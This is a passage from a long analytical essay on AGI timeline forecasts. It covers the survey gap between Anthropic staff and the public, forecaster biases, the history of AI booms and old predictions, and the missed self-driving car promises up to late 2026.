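Anthropic is the best-documented case. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 and has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Investors who pay that much presumably expect AI to become far more capable, so employees with shares would lose a lot of money if it didn't.

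Lab employees can have a stake in the mission as well as in money. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking about a pledge all the co-founders had made to donate two-thirds of their equity. Someone who makes that pledge has less to gain financially but probably needs the mission to matter even more. Colleagues may also adopt each other's beliefs. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article on how Dario Amodei uses essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to lead the staff.

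In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for them. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
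|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows count only adults with jobs, and the last row only adults who use AI at work.

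The method wasn't ideal, but the gap is too large to be an artefact of it. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. The staff who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic. But if Anthropic had about 5,000 employees at the time, the company as a whole would match the public's 39% only if just one in five of those who didn't answer shared the majority's view.

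The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Motive could still have biased their forecasts without biasing their views of the present, because of the limit Kunda described. Anyone can check what AI does today, but beliefs about 2030 are much easier to distort. Selection or better information about the speed of progress would explain the result equally well.

Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from experience. Staff and the public linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in very similar ways, so they don't seem to have different theories of the economy. Anthropic's staff also work in unusual conditions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff also knew some things that outsiders couldn't.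 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and much of what METR saw at the company is still redacted.

Experience can mislead, though. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI tools on programming tasks. Experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the developers' mistake is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

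Selection probably explains a good part of the gap too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that half the staff had worked at Anthropic for less than about nine months. By the time these recent hires applied, the company's leaders had been predicting powerful AI within a few years, and people who found this absurd were less likely to apply. Engineers who use AI agents all day at companies that don't sell them would be a fairer comparison group than the general public.

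### Differences between fields and employers

The gap between insiders and others is older than today's AI companies. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) analysed public predictions made since 2000. The median date predicted by AGI researchers was eighteen years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, and about 85% of the AGI researchers expected AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The samples were tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from the others.

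Grace considered three explanations: selection, expertise, and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Each should affect the spread of predicted dates differently. The planning fallacy might halve everyone's expected wait, selection would give extra weight to the earliest dates, and expertise might narrow the range. All three fitted the data about equally well. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of roughly two decades as a likely upper limit on the effect of selection, since expertise could account for some or all of the gap.

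People with short timelines are also more likely to publish them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. These five expect AI in about 2025 on average, while the average for all ten is about 2050.

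Large surveys avoid this problem by contacting researchers whether or not they have made a prediction. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers answered their 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but nobody knows what the 85% who didn't answer think about AGI. Even large surveys are subject to selection into the field, which could make the researchers' HLMI date too early in every survey. But it can hardly explain a thirteen-year change between 2022 and 2023, because a field's membership doesn't change that fast.

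*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found no systematic differences between the beliefs of its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If having a stake in AI strongly shortened timelines, or if insiders had much better information, the industry group should have stood out. But the panel's industry members don't all work at the companies with the most at stake, and economists who agree to spend hours forecasting AI may not be typical of their profession.

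Company leaders stand out. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Chief executives have the largest financial stake, the best information and perhaps the strongest selection for believing AGI is near, so their forecasts are the least useful for separating the effects of these three factors. Their staff don't all agree with them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

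### Motives to expect AGI later

Believing that AGI is distant is comfortable because it lets people carry on with their careers without thinking about whether a machine will replace them or do something worse. In Anthropic's survey, only one in twenty US workers thought AI could handle 80% or more of their job by 2030, and some of the rest may prefer not to think about it carefully.

Fear of professional embarrassment also tends to favour late dates, because someone who predicts AGI by 2030 can be publicly wrong in 2030, while someone who predicts it for 2080 will probably have retired or died by then. This pressure was stronger in 2020, when short timelines sounded eccentric, than it is now that heads of large companies announce them.

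Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus wrote that Nobel-calibre science requires logic, causal reasoning and originality that current AI did not firmly possess. He also called Schmidt's correct forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". After so many statements like these, he would find it awkward to move to a short timeline. He could still be right about science, where an idea usually has to pass experimental tests as well as a proof checker.

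If fear of embarrassment made timelines too long before 2022, some of the shortening since then could come from that fear easing. Forecasts would then have become less biased as they became shorter.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A single survey can't separate the effects of motive, selection and information, because all three predict that insiders will expect AGI sooner. They make different predictions about how a person's forecast will shift when that person's job, shares or access to results change.

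| Comparison | If motive matters | If selection matters | If information matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after joining a lab | Timeline shortens as the stake grows | Timeline was already short | Timeline shortens after seeing unpublished results |
| After leaving and selling all shares | Timeline lengthens | No change | No change until the knowledge is out of date |
| Staff with equal access but unequal shares | Those with more shares expect AGI sooner | No difference | No difference |
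| After the lab publishes its results | Gap with outsiders persists | Gap persists | Gap narrows |

Anthropic could run the third comparison with its own staff. Two engineers who joined a month apart, one before and one after a jump in the share price, may have very different amounts of money at stake but do the same work and see the same models. If, across many such pairs, the engineer with more at stake tended to expect AGI sooner, motive would be the best explanation.

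When the polling company repeated its survey of US adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem about ten days before the polling began. If information explains part of the gap between the public and insiders, we'd expect the public to move towards the insiders' view after seeing new results, as it did here. But the rise closed only about a tenth of the gap, and publicity could also have caused the rise.

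The evidence from job changes is only anecdotal. Nolan describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. Two months later, on the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon addressed a protest outside its headquarters that demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Coxon evidently didn't consider the danger remote after leaving, so the worry can't have depended on loyalty to an employer. However, Coxon may still own shares, and campaigning gives Coxon a new reason to consider the matter urgent. Carlsmith's move from a funder to Anthropic would be a useful case if he had published comparable timelines before and after it.

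Forecasts that go against a person's interest are more informative. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, although *AI 2027* had made him famous for the earlier one. The annualized revenue of three leading AI companies nearly quintupled during 2025, so the money at stake was growing fast. Yet most forecasters in FutureSearch's chart who revised their timelines that year moved them later. LEAP's superforecasters, most of whom have no obvious stake in AI, raised their estimates of its impact more than the experts did. Motive may well affect how early some insiders' dates are, but it is a poor explanation for these changes.

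### Why a motive doesn't make a forecast wrong

A motive changes how strong a person's opinion is as evidence, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose a disinterested insider would predict AGI soon 90% of the time if it is near, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who thought the chance of AGI soon was 20% should raise it to 43% after hearing the prediction. Now suppose the insider owns so many shares that they would make the same prediction 80% of the time even if AGI were far off. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and the listener should raise the probability only to 22%.

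A listener who had raised their estimate to 43% because of the insider's prediction should therefore return almost to 20% on learning about the shares, but has no reason to go lower. A prediction that someone would have made anyway is very weak evidence, and it isn't evidence that the opposite is true. Most of the AI Digest respondents had careers that depended on AI, yet their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right.

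The discount also applies only to opinions. An Anthropic employee's shares don't change whether a computer-checked proof is correct, but they may influence which results the company publishes and how it describes them. Tests by outsiders such as METR and Epoch AI therefore deserve more weight.

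## How does the present compare with earlier AI booms?

AI researchers made badly premature predictions long before any of them owned shares in an AI company. AI had two earlier booms, one from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s and one in the 1980s, and disappointment and funding cuts followed each. Sceptics often cite this history to argue that the present excitement will end the same way.

### The founders' predictions

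In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech to operations researchers that he had prepared with Allen Newell, another founder of AI. In the speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

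Several working programs had encouraged Simon and Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's examples. One program proved mathematical theorems, one learned to tell an O from an A, one played decent checkers, one composed counterpoint, and one designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples, but he and Newell thought computers were about to move beyond problems with explicit goals and known methods to vaguer ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy.

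The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. The theorem prediction took about as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program called EQP solved in 1996. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that computers would do both, but underestimated how long it would take by a factor of about four.

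Other founders were just as hopeful. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, according to Muehlhauser, who traced many famous predictions to their original sources. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would far surpass people by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, which lengthened his expected wait from 16 years to 24.

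Some of the best-known quotations are weaker evidence of hype than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and some manual jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, as almost ready to explore the Moon.

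### Why the early successes did not extend

Programs of this period typically solved a problem by searching through possible sequences of steps. With 30 choices at each step, looking four steps ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight steps ahead means checking 656 billion. A computer 900 times faster can look only two steps further. This growth in the number of sequences, called the combinatorial explosion, hardly matters in a small demonstration but can make the same program useless on a larger problem.

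Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle in which two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard and the other 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A program that tries one arrangement after another has an enormous number to check. But no arrangement can work, because the two missing squares are the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. Nobody knew how to make a program find and use such facts for itself.

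Programs needed even more knowledge to understand language. Michie borrows an example in which a city council refuses some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councillors, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. A program has to know something about politics to tell the difference. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects.

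Ordinary movement was hard for the same reason. A few equations could describe the conditions that Apollo's guidance computer had to handle on the way to the Moon. A robot sent to the tobacconist's would have to cope with blocked stairs, locked doors and bad weather, and nobody could program a response to every possibility.

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. Mastering chess turned out to require far less than that, and Deep Blue could do little besides play chess.

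In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damaging review of the field, which the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed with comments from four other scientists, including Michie. According to an encyclopedia article, *Lighthill report*, the review found work on general-purpose robots entirely disappointing and chess programs no better than human amateurs. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut funding, although one historian whom Muehlhauser cites thinks overall funding held up and dates a new boom from 1975.

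Lighthill's own forecast failed too. He expected researchers to abandon this central part of AI within 25 years, leaving only practical automation and the study of the brain.

### How many experts shared the optimism?

Michie's article also reports the 1972 poll of computer scientists mentioned earlier. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He published the results only as a graph. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives these numbers from that graph.

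| Years until human-level AI, from 1972 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Müller and Bostrom print almost the same figures as percentages, but theirs add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

Only 17 of the 63 who answered, or 27%, expected human-level AI within twenty years. The median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey, as Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism*. Respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years, so some who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. Even so, most of these researchers were much less optimistic than Minsky or Good had been.

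A serious limitation of the poll is that respondents may have shared Simon's optimism in 1957 and lost it by 1972, after machine translation had failed and Simon's ten-year deadline had passed. For the earlier years, only individual reactions survive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress in 1961 and asked whether he would live long enough to see it. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at the prediction about the world championship, "because I knew too much about chess".

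An outsider could therefore have found good reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours.

Michie was more hopeful than most people in the poll. He listed seven abilities that a simple but complete intelligent system would need, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes. Experimental programs had already shown each ability separately, so he thought a primitive version of such a system was not far off. The least understood ability was generalising from past examples, and researchers needed decades to make machines good at it.

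### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert knowledge offered a way around the combinatorial explosion. In the 1960s, researchers at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds using rules taken from chemists. For one compound in Michie's article, 14.7 million molecular structures fitted the chemical formula. DENDRAL's rules and one kind of laboratory measurement cut these to 1.3 million, and a second measurement left only one structure. On some classes of compound, DENDRAL outperformed chemists with doctorates.

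Companies built hundreds of such expert systems in the 1980s. The first commercial success, R1, checked and completed customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont used 100 systems. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

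These systems did useful work, but success in one area didn't carry over to the next, because engineers had to interview specialists and write a new set of rules by hand for each subject. The programs didn't learn from experience and often failed on cases their rules didn't cover. As the rules multiplied, they became expensive to maintain. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and the Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals.

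Some senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against raising expectations too far. That same year, Minsky told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

The excitement about expert systems in the 1980s also had little to do with AGI. Muehlhauser found that a large collection of AI forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had no clear connection with expert systems. So the 1980s are a good precedent for companies overestimating a product, but not for experts expecting AGI too soon.

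### Do people always say twenty years?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI predictions. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Just over a third of the dates (34 of 95) fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The share was similar among people labelled experts (34%) and the rest (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

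A twenty-year forecast is convenient for a researcher because it makes their work seem important and can't be proved wrong until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

The comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the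 predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the samples are small. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

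The comparison with failed predictions is flawed in a different way, because failed predictions tend to have short timelines. By 2012, a 1990 prediction that AI would take ten years had failed, but a 1990 prediction that it would take forty had not. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if the failed predictions nevertheless resemble the whole collection, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones.

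AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 entries left after removing duplicates and statements that weren't about general AI. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far away as those made later. The six from before 1980 all put AI less than the overall median of 30 years away, a result that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. All six were public statements, and the respondents in Michie's poll gave much later dates, so the people who made public predictions were probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

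A constant forecast of twenty years would not prove bias, because a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year will always expect the same wait. A habit of saying "twenty years" also cannot explain why expected waits became much shorter after 2020.

### The three periods compared

| | 1956 to 1973 | 1980s | 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | Faster computers, but no regular measure of AI ability | Faster computers, but no regular measure of general ability | Many benchmarks; METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months |
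| Paying use | Almost none | Savings of tens of millions of dollars a year at leading users | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026 |
| Spending | Mostly government research grants | Government programmes and an industry worth billions by 1988 | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly private |
| Performance outside demonstrations | Poor in translation and robotics | Good on narrow tasks, poor beyond them | Strong on work with checkable results, but below Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
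| Forecasts of intermediate steps | Simon and Newell far too early | Fifth Generation missed its main goals | Mostly too low or about right; *AI 2027* and company leaders too early |

The clearest difference is that forecasters can now extrapolate from several years of test results and check whether the trend continues. Michie wrote in 1973 that forecasters had no "objective basis" for predicting the rate of progress and could only collect opinions. Sarma and colleagues still complain that too few forecasts have resolved, but nobody in 1973 had even a small set of scored forecasts.

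*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), however, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters' consistent underestimates of AI progress came after that analysis.

The spending row is the least useful for judging when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues reasonably treat investment as partly a series of informed bets by people with money at stake, but companies made informed bets on expert systems too. Today's much larger sums show how strongly investors believe in AI, and also mean a disappointment would cost more.

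The present most resembles earlier booms in how AI performs outside demonstrations. Existing models are strongest when a computer can check the answer, and Simon and Newell's programs also did best on well-defined problems. But language models can handle a much wider range of problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy in seconds or identifying who "they" refers to in Michie's sentence about the councillors.

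### Was AI overhyped twice, and so again now?

Two failures are weak evidence about a third case. One simple way to measure them is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another failure as:

(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no past cases, the rule gives a 50% chance that the next boom will fail. After two failed booms it gives 75%, which raises the odds of failure from even to 3 to 1. A single result in AI's favour with a likelihood ratio of 3 would therefore cancel the evidence from both booms.

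The figure also depends on which cases we count. The 1980s boom was mostly not about AGI, and without it the rule gives 67%. If we instead count the deep-learning boom of the 2010s as a success, the rule gives 60%. The rule also assumes the cases are alike, but the table gives good reasons to think they aren't.

Some sceptics make the stronger point that every prediction of AGI whose date has passed has been wrong. This is true, but it will remain true until AGI arrives, however soon that is. The failed predictions show that AGI is harder than the field's founders believed, but they are weak evidence about how many difficulties remain.

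Sceptics can fairly conclude that impressive demonstrations have misled some of the best people in the field. Simon and Minsky understood their programs better than anyone, but they misjudged which problems would be hard because they assumed that success at chess or theorem-proving would extend to everything else. Patel's case for AGI by 2030 also depends on success in one area, mathematics, extending to other work, although he has more evidence for this than they had.

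Believers can point out that most of the researchers in Michie's poll did not expect AGI soon, so the history doesn't show that experts as a group always expect it soon. They can add that language models have largely overcome two of the obstacles that ended the first boom, understanding ordinary language and generalising from examples. Correcting today's forecasts for optimism like the founders' also doesn't make AGI remote. The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question puts AGI about four years away. If that forecast is too optimistic by the same factor of four as the predictions about chess and theorems, AGI will arrive in about 2042, five years before the date researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI.

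## What do the missed self-driving predictions of the 2010s show?

Self-driving cars are a closer precedent for AGI than the booms of the 1950s and 1980s. They depend on neural networks, as language models do, and large companies spent billions of dollars developing them. Between 2016 and 2019, several of those companies promised driverless taxis within a few years, and nearly all missed their dates.

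### What the companies promised

In an August 2016 press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford announced that it would deliver a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021". *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that Ford would sell it to ordinary drivers later. BMW and Volvo had chosen the same year for their driverless cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

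A month later, Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further, predicting in *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Fortune (2016) reported that he also predicted private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025.

Elon Musk made the boldest claim, at a Tesla investor event in April 2019. "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road," he said, as quoted in Jalopnik's *All the Big Claims Elon Musk Made About Tesla's Autonomous Driving Plans*. He added that regulators would not approve them everywhere. When asked about some of the figures for what owners could earn from the cars, he replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

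| Date | Company | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | Ford | High-volume driverless car for ride sharing | 2021 | Never delivered; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Sept 2016 | Lyft | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Sept 2016 | Lyft | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
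| Oct 2016 | Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Nov 2017 | General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise | Commercial driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Mar 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | 2020 | Just over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
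| Apr 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020 |

In January 2025, Musk was still promising Tesla's first driverless service, which he planned to launch in Austin by June, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla started carrying passengers there in June, but with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Other people in the industry were more careful. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), said in March 2016 that the technology might take three years to reach some places and thirty to reach others. In January 2017, Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* pointed out at the time that Lyft's dates were much more ambitious than the carmakers'. According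 to Jalopnik, Waymo and most other companies were already postponing their target dates by the time Musk promised a million robotaxis.

The failed predictions therefore came from companies with something to sell, so they are a poor guide to what disinterested experts believed. Among today's AGI forecasts, they most resemble those of AI company leaders and are less relevant to the shorter timelines of academic researchers and Metaculus users.

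### Why a good demonstration was not enough

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that a truck at Carnegie Mellon University had driven itself on roads in 1986 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said that in about 2014 a friend at what became Waymo took him on a basically perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close.

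Karpathy describes what followed as a "march of nines", in which each step, such as going from 90% reliability to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three of these steps in his five years there, or roughly one every two years.

Suppose a car completes 99% of its miles without a serious mistake, so that it makes one every 100 miles on average. If each tenfold cut in mistakes takes T years, the wait until the car is reliable enough is:

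T × log10(present failure rate / acceptable failure rate)

Waymo estimates that human drivers have one injury crash every 265,000 miles (3.77 per million miles) on the kinds of streets its cars use. Its own cars have one about every 1.5 million miles. The table shows how long our imaginary car would take to match them, assuming that each step takes two years and each mistake injures someone.

| Miles between failures | Success rate per mile | Tenfold cuts needed after 99% | Years |
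|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 2 | 4 |
| 265,000 (human drivers) | 99.9996% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1.5 million (Waymo) | 99.99993% | 4.2 | 8 |

Most driving mistakes injure nobody. If only one in ten caused an injury, the car would need one fewer step. But the industry did wait about five to eight years after its cars already seemed to drive well.

Demonstrations misled people because even a car much less safe than a human driver will usually complete a short ride. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles has an 82% chance of completing a 20-mile ride without failing (0.99^20). A car as safe as a human driver will almost certainly complete it too. A perfect ride is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the safer car, so seeing one should hardly have changed anyone's forecast. Karpathy now says he is "very unimpressed by demos"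 of anything.

The later steps are hard because the remaining mistakes happen in rare situations, such as someone waving traffic down a different road. Engineers may have to drive a very long way to find each one, and fixing it may cause problems elsewhere. Companies made the task easier by limiting where their cars could go. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads it has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). This makes a service possible years earlier, but the company must then expand area by area. Musk's plan had no such limits, which is partly why a million cars in a year seemed possible to him.

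Regulators also have to approve driverless services, and they can withdraw permission after an accident. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

Removing the driver also saves less labour than it appears to, because remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get into difficulty. Karpathy suspects that these staff do more than passengers realise, and that companies have partly moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them". He also thought in 2025 that Waymo's service was still uneconomical, given the cost of the cars and their upkeep. He stressed that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

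### Self-driving in late 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human figure includes an upward correction because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an American road safety institute, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though the study's data end in 2024.

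Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, made changes and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame, and another car seemed to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and its motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

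Nobody was hurt in the November incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in the other places that had them. In total, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The low crash rates aren't evidence against the ban, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. A road closure is also the kind of rare situation that makes the later nines slow to reach, and the company's first attempt to fix the problem did not work.

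Waymo's growth also shows the risk of extrapolating a steep trend. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the pace continued. At that pace, they would have reached about 3.5 million by November 2026, roughly seven times the actual number. More rides require more cars, depots and permits, and a company can't double these every five months for long.

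The companies were badly wrong about dates and even more wrong about scale. Waymo's recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, less than half a percent of the fleet Musk promised for 2020. But the companies were right that driverless taxis were possible. People who concluded from the delays that the technology would never work were also wrong.

### How well does the comparison apply to AGI?

Karpathy used self-driving to argue that useful AI agents would also take about a decade. He thinks professional software has the same problem as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He also thinks software engineering is harder than driving in some ways, because it includes a far wider range of tasks.

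Patel objected in the interview that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have to some degree, so introducing AI into a new profession might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted this because the models still had many gaps. Waymo's trouble with freeways supports him, since its system did not transfer smoothly to a different kind of road in the same region even after hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

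Patel also objected that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, so a company can deploy a working system much faster. Karpathy agreed, and said software was "a million times easier" to change than anything physical. The slow growth in Waymo's rides is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread, and an even poorer one to when someone will build it.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 10% of its attempts, and a computer can check each proof. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one correct proof, and the failures use only computing time. A car can't try a junction 22 times and keep the best result. Much AI research is more like proving theorems than driving, because a failed experiment wastes money but rarely hurts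 anyone. Slow progress on cars is therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI will soon automate much of AI research.

The missed self-driving predictions are better evidence about AGI in the full sense, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. That work includes jobs like air traffic control and prescribing drugs, where mistakes can kill, and many more where nobody can quickly check the result. Wiblin describes a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concludes that models still struggle with this kind of messy work.

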